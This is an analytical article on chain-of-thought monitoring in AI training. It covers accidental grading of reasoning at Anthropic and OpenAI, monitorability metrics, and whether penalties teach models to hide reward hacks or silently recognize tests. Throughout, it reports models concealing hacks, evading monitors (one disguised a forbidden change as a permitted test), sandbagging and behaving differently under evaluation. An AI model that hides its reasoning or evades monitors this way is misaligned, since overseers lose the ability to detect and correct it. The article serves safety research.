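In the March study, reinforcement learning made a model less able to control its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra, unlike earlier models, became more able to do so during reinforcement learning. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and training were very different, but they show that more reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce this ability.

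OLMo-3-7B was a small model trained only on mathematics. It probably needed its written steps to reach the answers, and nothing in that training rewarded it for following instructions about how to write them. Training could therefore have strengthened the steps while weakening the model's ability to change how it wrote them. If its reasoning also grew longer during training, the added length alone would have lowered its score.

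Astra depends less on written steps. OpenAI found that the model's gains in controllability correlated with its gains in ability without a chain of thought. One possible explanation is that a model that relies less on the text for its working can more freely write what an instruction asks for. But both abilities could instead have a common cause, and OpenAI was still investigating. Researchers could test the explanation by training models of several sizes on the same tasks and measuring both abilities throughout, while holding the length of the reasoning constant.

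In November 2026, OpenAI researchers published a study of how training had changed the company's models from GPT-5 to Astra. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the models increasingly solved hard tasks without recording the intermediate steps in detail. The researchers linked this loss of transparency to the models' growing capabilities, their architecture, training methods and efforts to reduce computing costs. Besides reinforcement learning, the training methods could include training on text from earlier models, which might teach a new model to reason as tersely as they did.

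The later study's finding about the role of architecture and the system card can both be true, even though OpenAI was quite confident in the card that architectural changes did not explain Astra's greater controllability. The study was about transparency more generally than the card's statement, which was about following instructions. A change in architecture could let a model do more of its work internally and write less, without making it better at following instructions about its text.

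Developers could lose monitorability by choosing a model that is cheaper to run, even if they never penalize what the chain of thought contains. According to Инк's account of earlier OpenAI research, a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but its reasoning needs more computation, which is expensive for a company handling millions of requests.

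### Control on instruction and concealment under a penalty

A model that scores well on CoT-Control can follow many different instructions about its reasoning as soon as it receives them. Obfuscated reward hacking requires only one narrow habit, such as not mentioning test edits, which a penalty can reinforce over thousands of attempts.

A low controllability score therefore gives little assurance that a model won't learn to hide its reasoning when its chain of thought is penalized. Nobody measured the controllability of the agent in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, but it was probably low, since more capable models still scored poorly a year later. Yet the agent learned to hide nearly all of its remaining hacks. OpenAI warned in its March article that direct optimization pressure could reduce monitorability even if controllability stayed low.

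A high score doesn't show that a model will hide its hacks either. Most of the worrying results for Astra come from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In some of the later study's tests, according to Инк, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors, so the researchers treat controllability as an indirect indicator of risk.

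Both abilities could still affect how quickly a penalty leads to concealment. In the invented example of genuine work, open hacks and silent hacks, a model that more easily leaves a plan out of its reasoning might start with more silent hacks. If silent hacks started at 10% of attempts instead of 1%, and open hacks at 40% instead of 49%, silent hacks would overtake genuine work in the second round instead of the third. Nobody has tested whether CoT-Control scores predict the starting share of silent hacks. A developer could test this by counting silent hacks in models with different scores before applying a penalty.

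### Can models hide only simple hacks?

OpenAI's 2025 agent could edit a test without planning it in writing, so the result may apply only to simple hacks. The tests of Astra partly support this view. OpenAI found no reasoning hidden in unrelated text. It also found that Astra's advantage over Sol at evading a chain-of-thought monitor was greatest when reasoning effort was low and the sabotage task came with step-by-step instructions, which left the model less to work out. OpenAI concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks a model can complete without a chain of thought.

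But this limit depends on the model. In the earlier example, the penalty would remove a complicated hack that passed the tests only 15% of the time without a written plan. If a later model succeeds at the same hack 60% of the time without a written plan, and the monitor still flags only 2% of these attempts, the hack's average reward is 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588. Genuine work would probably improve too, but even if its pass rate doubled from 20% to 40%, its average reward would be only 0.38, so training with the same penalty would favor the hack without a written plan.

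An agent may also be able to divide a complicated hack into simple steps. It can look at a file, make a small change, run the tests and respond to the result, using the files and command output as its memory. Each step may need little written reasoning, even if the whole sequence would be too hard to plan internally. This would leave more evidence in the agent's actions, which a monitor with the full transcript could check. But in one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra got past such a monitor by presenting a forbidden change as a permitted test alongside its real work.

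## Reasoning graded by accident in released models

In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that graders also read some of their production models' reasoning during training, although both companies try to avoid this. The pressure was probably much weaker than in the experiments, but the training runs were far larger.

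### Anthropic's disclosures

The earliest known case is Claude Opus 4. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, graders saw the model's chains of thought, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that parts of the training process for some earlier models could in principle have penalized unwanted content in the reasoning. Anthropic did not use those parts for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it was still refraining from training on the chain of thought.

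A technical error then caused the reward to take the chain of thought into account in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. A grader is more likely to penalize the reasoning on such a topic than on a mathematics problem. Redwood Research thinks the error could have affected the model's behavior despite the small share of episodes, especially because they occurred disproportionately late in training.

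Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the chain of thought. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but the report gives no separate percentages for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the model's reasoning as generally legible and predictive of its actions, but warns that the error could have influenced how this and other recent models use their reasoning.

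The error also affected later models. A commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that it occurred in 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8.

According to the risk report, Anthropic made another exception to its practice when it fine-tuned Mythos Preview on some transcripts from earlier models after screening the transcripts with filters that could read the chain of thought. Such filtering is also CoT pressure.

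### When a grader's access becomes a penalty

A grader that can see the chain of thought puts pressure on it only if the reasoning affects the score. A program that checks a spreadsheet cell for the right number can receive the whole transcript and ignore the reasoning. But a language model that rates the whole transcript may give a lower score if the reasoning includes "I'll make this number up".

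For a given attempt, the effect of access is

Δ = r(output, CoT) − r(output),

where r(output, CoT) is the score from a grader that sees both and r(output) is the score from the same grader without the chain of thought. If Δ is zero on average for every kind of reasoning, access only adds noise to the reward. If Δ tends to be negative when the reasoning mentions cheating, training discourages such mentions.

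Readers of Redwood's post disagreed about which description fits Anthropic's error. One argued that the affected tasks had checkable results, so the model's thoughts would not have affected the score. Another replied that developers often base a grader's instructions on their general rules for the model's behavior, and such a grader would mark down a stated intent to misbehave. Even a grader instructed to look only at task completion might penalize a stated intent to cheat.

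Anthropic's account supports the second reader for at least some episodes. Preference models, which are trained to score responses by how much people would prefer them, received the reasoning as input in some cases. Anthropic accepts that this would have supervised the reasoning to some extent, but does not know whether the effect on Mythos Preview's reasoning was significant.

Anthropic's published tests address the question only indirectly. To look for information hidden in the wording of Opus 4.6's reasoning, Anthropic fine-tuned two copies of the model's base version on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original reasoning and the other with paraphrases by a different Claude model. Both copies did about equally well on competition problems, so the original wording probably contained little useful information that the paraphrases lost. But a model that left a plan out of its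 reasoning would also pass this test. The tested version was also from before the end of training, and the smaller error occurred mostly late in training.

A more suggestive result comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 referred to the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. CoT pressure could cause a drop like this, but so could many other differences between the models. To separate the causes, Anthropic would have to repeat the training without the error. For the same reason, nobody can say whether the error contributed to Mythos Preview's unspoken awareness of tests, which Anthropic measured with a method it had not applied to earlier models.

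### OpenAI's evidence that little changed

OpenAI found its own cases after it built a system that automatically detects when training grades chains of thought and ran it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that language model graders had been able to read the reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (attempts).

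Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure, partly because OpenAI's models seemed willing to describe their intent to misbehave. Outsiders had therefore been unable to tell from the finished model's readable reasoning that a grader had seen some chains of thought during training.

One of OpenAI's two main reasons to think that the exposure did little harm was a comparison of graders that could read the chain of thought with graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. This is good evidence against a strong penalty, but the differences caused by rewording could hide a weak one. Redwood Research considers it plausible that rewording the prompt alone changes 3% of scores, in which case the comparison could miss a 1% change caused by access.

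OpenAI also found that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### How the monitorability score is calculated

The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*. Its basic form is the monitor's recall multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of runs without the behavior that the monitor doesn't flag). The researchers call it g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates.

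They chose g-mean² over F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, because F1 depends on how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad runs and leaves 99% of good runs unflagged. F1 is 0.99 for a model that misbehaves in half its runs, but 0.66 for one that misbehaves in 1% of its runs, because half the flags are then false alarms. The g-mean² is 0.98 for both models, so a change in how often a model misbehaves isn't mistaken for a change in monitorability.

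OpenAI's suite contains 13 evaluations of three types, run in 24 environments. In one type, outcome-property evaluations, the researchers can independently establish what the model did. For example, a model that passes the tests on an impossible coding task must have subverted them, and the monitor has to find evidence of this.

Process evaluations use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. For one physics problem about the speed of a muon, human experts listed three sets of concepts that lead to a solution. When the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of these sets in the model's reasoning. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model used none of the routes, so there are no reliable negative cases. The researchers therefore set the true negative rate to 1.

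Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt and test whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Such evaluations need a different measure of recall, because a model may give the same answer for other reasons. Suppose a model guesses on a question with four options, so it picks option D 25% of the time. The researchers add a hint that the answer is D. The model now follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 85% of the time.

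The researchers can observe only the 25% and the 85%. The hint must account for at least the 60-percentage-point difference, which is 60/85 = 71% of the D answers. They therefore give the monitor full marks for recall if it flags at least 71% of these answers. If it flags 50%, its adjusted recall is 0.50/0.71, or about 0.71. The final score is the adjusted recall multiplied by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs with the hint and one for runs without it.

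The adjustment is fair to monitors but somewhat lenient. In this example, the hint influenced 80 of the 85 D answers (94%), so a monitor could miss a quarter of them and still receive the maximum score.

To test the evaluations, the researchers also trained simple model organisms under direct CoT pressure. The evaluations detected the resulting obfuscation, so a flat score is evidence that a model's reasoning has not become much less informative in general. It is weaker evidence about any particular subject, partly because the score is an average. If one environment's score fell from 0.9 to 0.5, an equally weighted average over 24 environments would fall by less than 0.02. OpenAI also notes that many properties remain untested.

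OpenAI has since released datasets and reference code from the suite, so other developers can make similar comparisons before and after an error.

### A rare statement could disappear without changing the score

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion but describes a harmful outcome that the evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose that in 0.1% of the trajectories scored by the affected grader, the model mentions in its reasoning that it has misaligned, power-seeking goals. The grader scores these trajectories worse and all others normally. The model learns to stop mentioning the goals, but its reasoning doesn't change in any other important way.

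For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the share of all trajectories with such a penalty would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or 1.5 in 100,000. The review mistakenly gives 1.5 in 10,000, which matches a footnote where the grader's score changes in 1% of the affected trajectories. A comparison of graders that can't detect a 1% disagreement can't detect a 0.1% disagreement either.

The monitorability score could also stay the same if a model that used to volunteer a remark about its goals once in 1,000 ordinary tasks stopped doing so. The suite includes a power-seeking survey, but that test measures whether a monitor can recognize behavior the model has shown.

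This would not necessarily make the model's harmful actions harder to catch. Redwood expects the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. Developers would mainly lose evidence that the model is misaligned, which they would want before deploying it or training a successor on its output. OpenAI may already know that the scenario didn't happen, since anyone who had read enough transcripts would probably have noticed such remarks. OpenAI staff told Redwood they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

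Redwood's reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the exposure would otherwise raise about deploying the affected models. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed statements about power-seeking goals, or something similarly concerning, at around 3%. Both numbers are personal judgments, and the second is followed by a question mark in the review. They also depend on some trust in OpenAI, because the reviewer would not find the published evidence convincing if OpenAI had selected it to reassure readers.

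### How small a pressure matters

If training follows the multiplication rule used earlier for genuine work and hacks, even a penalty this rare could change a model. Suppose attempts earn 0.5 on average, but an attempt that mentions misaligned goals earns 0 whenever the affected grader scores it. That grader scores only 1.5% of attempts, so attempts that mention the goals earn 0.985 × 0.5 = 0.4925 on average. Their share of all attempts then shrinks by about 1.5% per round. It halves in 46 rounds and falls to a hundredth of its original level in about 305, however rare the mentions were at the start.

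The result is more reassuring with ordinary gradient ascent, which changes rare behavior more slowly. A remark that appears once in 1,000 attempts might become only slightly less common in the same number of rounds. What the model learns on other tasks could also eliminate or preserve the remark, so these calculations can't replace a measurement.

Redwood's reviewer uses a simple scaling assumption. If the standard deviation in reward due to the chain of thought is one ten-thousandth of the total standard deviation, then training on 10 million trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as training on 1,000 trajectories in which the reward depends only on the chain of thought. In theory, this holds for the simplest kind of reinforcement learning with small updates, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it.

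Even a very small fraction of a frontier training run can be large compared with an academic experiment. The review's guess for the whole run is 10 trillion tokens. At 1.5 in 100,000, penalized trajectories would contain 150 million tokens, compared with 1.5 billion under the misprinted figure. The correction therefore makes this part of Redwood's argument ten times weaker, unless the grader's score changed in 1% of the affected trajectories. OpenAI treats the real size of the run as commercially sensitive.

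OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. In all but one, the grading affected more samples than it had in any of the released models. Features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood finds this evidence convincing for the features OpenAI tested, but training may remove rare admissions of misaligned goals at a different speed.

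To settle the remaining question, OpenAI would need to measure both the pressure and the model's sensitivity to it. Redwood proposes measuring the pressure as the average difference between the scores of graders with and without access, over several prompts for each, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. Averaging tends to cancel out random disagreements between graders but not a consistent penalty. Detecting a very rare penalty would still take a large sample. If 3% of scores flip at random from best to worst or the reverse, and access lowers another 0.1% from best to worst, the average difference would reach three standard errors after about 270,000 paired gradings.

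OpenAI could test the sensitivity by repeating its experiments with a model that occasionally states misaligned goals. If those statements persisted under much more training pressure than the released models had experienced, most of Redwood's concern would be resolved.

### Checks for accidental exposure

Simple checks could have caught some of these errors before training. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. If 8% of episodes expose the chain of thought, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 1 in 4,000. At 1.5%, as in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the chance is 22%. At 0.01%, the inspection would almost certainly miss the error, and developers would need about 30,000 examples for a 95% chance of finding it. They could also sample the final part of training separately, because errors there may have more influence on the finished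 model.

Another check is to edit only the chain of thought in a stored trajectory and recalculate the reward. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning. A developer can automate this for thousands of trajectories. But arbitrary edits would not reveal a grader that reacts only to rare statements, as in Redwood's scenario. It would be better to insert sentences that a grader might penalize, such as a plan to cheat or a statement about hidden goals.

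A commenter on the post points out that software teams routinely run automatic tests before deploying a change, and that similar tests could catch this problem. For example, a test could place a unique string in the chain of thought and stop the training job if the string appears in the grader's input. This would detect that the grader had access to the chain of thought even if the chain of thought did not affect the grade.

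Redwood guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for screening environments would have taken a couple of weeks. It suspects that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them, although it calls this speculation. Redwood is more worried about the process than about the damage to these models, because similar mistakes could be much more serious with more capable ones.

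### Other influences on Claude's reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood believes that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into their chains of thought than OpenAI's models do. In an appendix to Redwood's post, he attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, which he thinks has in effect optimized against the chain of thought. But he doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main cause.

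He suspects that Claude does not distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its output, and sometimes does its thinking in the output. Training pressure on the output can then spread to the reasoning, as in the experiments with output penalties. He also finds it plausible that in some of the transcripts used to start the model's training, an earlier model clearly reasoned about something without writing it in its chain of thought. The new model may learn to do the same.

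Anthropic's documents give some support to the explanation about transcripts. Anthropic used reasoning from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, to initialize the behavior of Opus 4.6. Anthropic traces this practice, in a footnote to the Mythos Preview risk report, back through successive models to some that had incentives to minimize harmful content in their reasoning. A habit learned under those incentives could therefore reach a new model even if no grader saw that model's chain of thought.

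The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also fits Greenblatt's view. According to a reader's summary of Anthropic's results, exposing the chain of thought in far fewer episodes did not significantly change how often the model completed secret tasks undetected in SHADE-Arena, or its results on the process evaluations from *Monitoring Monitorability*. Opus 4.8 had the least controllable chains of thought of any Anthropic model in some time, possibly because of the reduced exposure. But the two models may differ in other ways, and if Opus 4.8 learned from its predecessors' transcripts, it could have inherited some effects of the error even though Anthropic had mostly fixed it.

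## Whether the same argument applies to suspicion of being tested

A developer who keeps finding sentences such as "this may be a test" in a model's chains of thought could try to remove them with a penalty. The model would lose the reward for an attempt if a monitor flagged its chain of thought, as it did for written plans to hack in OpenAI's experiment. The developer would hope that the model stops telling tests apart from real use, so that its test results again predict its behavior in deployment.

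Developers have practical reasons to want fewer mentions of testing in a model's chain of thought. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. Penalizing those mentions in training might have removed that obstacle, whether or not it made the model less aware of tests.

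### Recognizing a test and mentioning it

Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, and m the share of those runs in which it says so. The share of all test runs in which the chain of thought mentions a test is then

v = r × m.

For example, a model that recognizes 60% of its tests and says so in half of those has a v of 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%. If a penalty lowers v to 3%, any of the following could have happened.

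| | Recognizes (r) | Says so (m) | Mentions (v) | Recognizes silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 60% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| After: awareness falls | 6% | 50% | 3% | 3% |
| After: only the words stop | 60% | 5% | 3% | 57% |
| After: some of each | 20% | 15% | 3% | 17% |

The developer sees the same tenfold fall in v in all three cases, but if the model recognizes tests just as often and only says so less, silent recognition nearly doubles. A v of 3% is consistent with any r from 3% to 100%.

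The formula leaves out several complications, none of which makes it easier to infer r from v. It assumes that the monitor makes no mistakes and that the model never mentions a test it hasn't recognized. Recognition here means that the model's computation represents the situation as a test in a way that can affect what the model does, which implies nothing about consciousness. The formula treats recognition as one thing, but *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is probably a collection of partly related phenomena, so different ways of measuring r may give different numbers.

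Developers still use v as a stand-in for r. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam's responses mentioned testing in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in a jailbreak evaluation. This comparison is better than looking at v alone because, if m is the same in both settings, the ratio of the two rates equals the ratio of the two recognition rates. But if m is close to zero, both rates will be close to zero however different the recognition rates are. The report also says that Beam mentioned tests significantly less often than another model, Inkling 1T, but this is harder to interpret because m may differ between the models.

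### The argument from reward hacking

Four conditions allowed silent hacks, which the chain of thought doesn't mention, to survive the penalty in OpenAI's experiment. Hacking raised the reward on the output, the agent could hack without writing about it, the penalty depended only on the text of the chain of thought, and the agent produced enough silent hacks for training to reinforce. If the same conditions hold for recognizing tests, penalizing a model for mentioning that it suspects a test should make it mention this less often, while it still recognizes tests at a high rate.

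Whether recognizing a test raises the reward is the most doubtful of these points. The best evidence comes from the training of o3. In a March 2026 follow-up to a study by Schoen and colleagues (2025), OpenAI reports that the rate at which o3's reasoning identified alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment environments. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests.

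Over the same period, the model did not get significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when asked about them afterwards. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model's propensity may have changed, rather than its capability. The model may have more often considered, unprompted, whether it was being tested, which would raise r in the formula, or more often written down its suspicion, which would raise m.

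OpenAI also tracked a broader category it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. In one impossible coding task, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. Metagaming rose on both alignment and capability tests, even in an environment where reasoning length hardly changed. OpenAI thinks that such reasoning may be broadly useful for earning reward, and that extensive reinforcement learning could therefore keep selecting for it.

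One comparison fits that explanation. OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Signs of evaluation awareness increased during training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to underperform. The increase therefore depended on the incentives in the scenario, but the comparison doesn't measure how much reward the model received for recognizing the evaluation.

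Other work offers some indirect support. The blog post *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* suggests that recognizing an alignment test helps a model earn reward, because the model then knows how to act. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic (more inclined to conform to what people seem to expect) also became better at detecting evaluation cues. Training that rewards pleasing the grader might therefore unintentionally increase evaluation awareness.

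The condition about writing is easier to accept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that in all six models it studied, a probe could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The separation was already present in two models that had only been pretrained. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and the next section covers better evidence of silent recognition. But a model probably doesn't need written steps to notice an obvious cue, though it may need them to combine several weak clues, as o3 does in some of its long discussions of grading.

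The penalty is designed to depend only on the text. A developer can make the monitor better at detecting hacks by letting it read the agent's actions. This helps much less with detecting whether the model has recognized a test, because a refusal looks the same either way.

Finally, a model may often recognize tests without saying so even before the penalty begins. If it mentions only half of the tests it recognizes, training has many silent attempts to reinforce, and mentions could disappear faster than open hacks did in the earlier example.

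### When recognition raises the reward, and when it does not

A hack raises the reward whenever the grader accepts it, but the effect of recognizing a test depends on the task. An agent that expects hidden checks may choose a safer workaround. On a math problem with a fixed answer, suspecting a test probably makes no difference. Recognizing a test can also lower the reward. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones it is supposed to refuse.

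The simple model of training from the earlier section, with invented numbers, shows what a penalty would do in each case. At the start, the model being trained recognizes 60% of its tests and mentions the test in half of those cases. The monitor flags 90% of mentions and nothing else, and a flagged attempt earns zero. The table's last two columns give the recognition rate after three rounds.

| Effect of recognition on reward | Success if recognized | Success if not | r without penalty | r with penalty |
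|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | 80% | 50% | 86% | 75% |
| None | 65% | 65% | 60% | 43% |
| Lowers it | 50% | 80% | 27% | 15% |

With the penalty, v is below 0.1% in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at mentions of being tested could not tell a model that recognizes 75% of its tests from one that recognizes 15%.

When recognizing a test raises the task reward, that reward conflicts with the chain-of-thought penalty, and training favors recognizing tests without mentioning them. The penalized model recognizes fewer tests than it would have without the penalty but more than it did at the start of training, and its chain of thought contains almost no mention of them.

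When recognition has no effect on the task reward, that reward neither protects it nor removes it. The penalty still lowers r in this example because it removes the attempts that mention a test, and the model recognized the test in all of those. Once the mentions are gone, r settles at

r(1 − m) / (1 − rm) = 0.30 / 0.70 = 43%.

If the model had initially mentioned 90% of the tests it recognized, r would have settled at 13%. The penalty therefore reduces awareness most in a model that often mentioned it at the start.

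However, reinforcement learning can amplify a model's tendency to behave differently under oversight even when the reward gives no advantage to doing so. *Training Natural Schemers* (Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in a specially prepared model, but mostly not in a control model.

When recognition lowers the reward, ordinary training already reduces recognition. In the example, r falls from 60% to 27% without any penalty. Adding the penalty reduces r further, but the developer can no longer follow the improvement by reading the chain of thought.

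Real training would mix all three cases. Before introducing a penalty, a developer could roughly estimate which one applies to a set of tasks by comparing the rewards of attempts that mention a test with those of attempts that don't. The second group would also include attempts in which the model recognized a test without saying so, and if these were common, the comparison would understate the difference that recognition makes to reward.

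### How recognition differs from a hack

The example assumes that recognition of the test varies between attempts at the same task. Hacking does vary this way, because it consists of actions an agent takes in some attempts and not in others. But recognition is a state, and the prompt may largely determine it. If a scenario contains an obvious cue, such as an email address at example.com, the model may recognize the test in every attempt.

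Suppose the model always recognizes 60% of the test prompts and never recognizes the other 40%. On the prompts it recognizes, there are no unaware attempts to reinforce, so training can only favor attempts that don't mention the test over those that do. The recognition rate then stays at 60% in every row of the table while the mentions disappear. The rate could still change through parameters that several tasks share, but the selection that reduced it in the example would be absent. Real prompts probably fall between these extremes, with some cues that a model always notices and others that it notices only occasionally.

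It is also much harder to verify whether a model recognized that it was being tested, because no program can check for this as one can check for edited tests. Donnelly and colleagues point out that asking the model about a prompt in a separate conversation doesn't reveal whether it recognized the test the first time. Knowing where the prompt came from isn't enough either, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and real users sometimes test models with jailbreaks.

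After training penalizes a model for mentioning that it might be in a test, the developer can't count the cases where it still suspects a test but doesn't say so. The closest substitute is to compare the model's behavior on test tasks and real tasks that are otherwise alike. This measures how much recognizing a test changes the model's behavior, but not how often the model recognizes one.

Another difference is that hacking is undesirable in itself, while recognizing a test is often a correct inference from the evidence. The same ability to notice an odd request can be useful in deployment. Beam's developers, for example, think that noticing a jailbreak attempt may make their model more robust to jailbreaks. To reduce r, a penalty would have to weaken the model's conclusion that it is being tested without weakening its general ability to read a situation. It therefore seems easier for a model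 to learn not to state its suspicion.

### How a penalty could reduce awareness itself

There is still a serious case for penalizing written suspicion, because suspicion may begin as a weak signal that grows as the model writes about it. Once the model remarks that a company name looks invented, it is more likely to go on to discuss who invented it and what they want to see. If training removes the first remark, the model may never firmly conclude that it is being tested. The case for penalizing written plans to hack rests on the same idea.

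The easiest way for a model to stop mentioning tests may also be to stop considering whether it is being tested. Models have a strong tendency to write down the reasoning they use, so training that removes the topic from the chain of thought could also remove it from the model's internal computation. If recognizing a test earns no extra reward, training would not push the model to keep doing it.

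Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found evidence that a model's mentions of being tested share some internal mechanisms with its suspicion of being tested. They had a language model mark the passages in which three open reasoning models raised the possibility of being tested. They trained a probe to recognize the activations behind those passages, then edited the weights that most closely matched the probe's direction. Weakening this direction cut the share of one model's responses that showed evaluation awareness from 17.7% to 0.8%. It also changed how often the models carried out harmful tasks, so the edit affected more than wording.

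These edits targeted an internal direction, however. When training penalizes text, any change that removes the text avoids the penalty, including one that only stops the model from disclosing its suspicion. A commenter on *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* warns that even an internal edit could reduce mentions of being tested to zero by making the model less inclined to say controversial things or less aware of what influences its decisions, while evaluation awareness continues to affect its behavior.

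The later training of o3 shows how hard it is to tell these outcomes apart. In an environment that tests whether the model will falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples near the end of the capabilities stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

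Results from other environments are evidence against a general loss of awareness. In the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI warns that training against the chain of thought, or against probes, may teach a model to avoid detection.

The penalty could also make test results more representative without changing r. If recognizing a test affects the model's behavior only when the model reasons about it in writing, removing that reasoning would remove the effect, even though the model still recognizes the test.

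### Whether recognition changes what a model does

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 5% of the tests it recognizes as tests and in 20% of the tests it doesn't. If it recognizes 60% of its tests, the measured rate is 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 20% = 11%. In deployment there are no tests to recognize, so the rate is 20%.

If the model mentions half of the tests it recognizes before any penalty, the developer can see that runs mentioning a test have a harmful rate of 5%, compared with about 14% for the rest, and has reason to doubt the overall rate of 11%. If a penalty then removes the mentions but not the recognition, the measured rate is still 11%, but in nearly all runs the model appears not to suspect a test. The score is as misleading as before, and the developer has less reason to doubt it. If recognizing a test did not affect the model's actions, its silence would not distort the score.

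A model that recognizes a test can score too high or too low. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

Schoen and colleagues edited chains of thought in tests for covert rule-breaking. *Xeno-Interpretability* summarizes their finding that explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning can increase them. OpenAI's follow-up confirms that remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" causally influenced how often the released o3 misbehaved. Editing the reasoning is a more direct test than comparing runs that happen to mention a test with runs that don't.

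Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) used a similar approach but reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. According to Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another reason to doubt that the effect is universal. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found that only five of 25 models had a gap above 1% between how often they complied with requests when they had reason to think their outputs were being observed and how often they complied when they did not.

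Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment shows how much models can differ. They gave the three edited models harmful tasks that required using a tool, such as forging an academic transcript. Each task had two versions, one with a real name, such as Stanford University, and one with an obviously invented name. The table gives the share of real-name tasks that each model carried out.

| Model | Unedited | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
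|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more harm when the edit strengthened their awareness of being tested, which fits the idea that a model takes fewer precautions when it thinks it is in a simulation. Qwen3 did twice as much harm when the edit weakened this awareness, so awareness may have been reducing the harm it did. But strengthening awareness did not make Qwen3 safer, so part of the change may be a side effect of the edit, especially since the edits that weakened awareness could be about five times as strong as those that strengthened it.

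Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models complied with two other sets of harmful prompts, which asked for text and involved no tools. They suggest this may be because a judge has difficulty scoring long answers that only partly comply.

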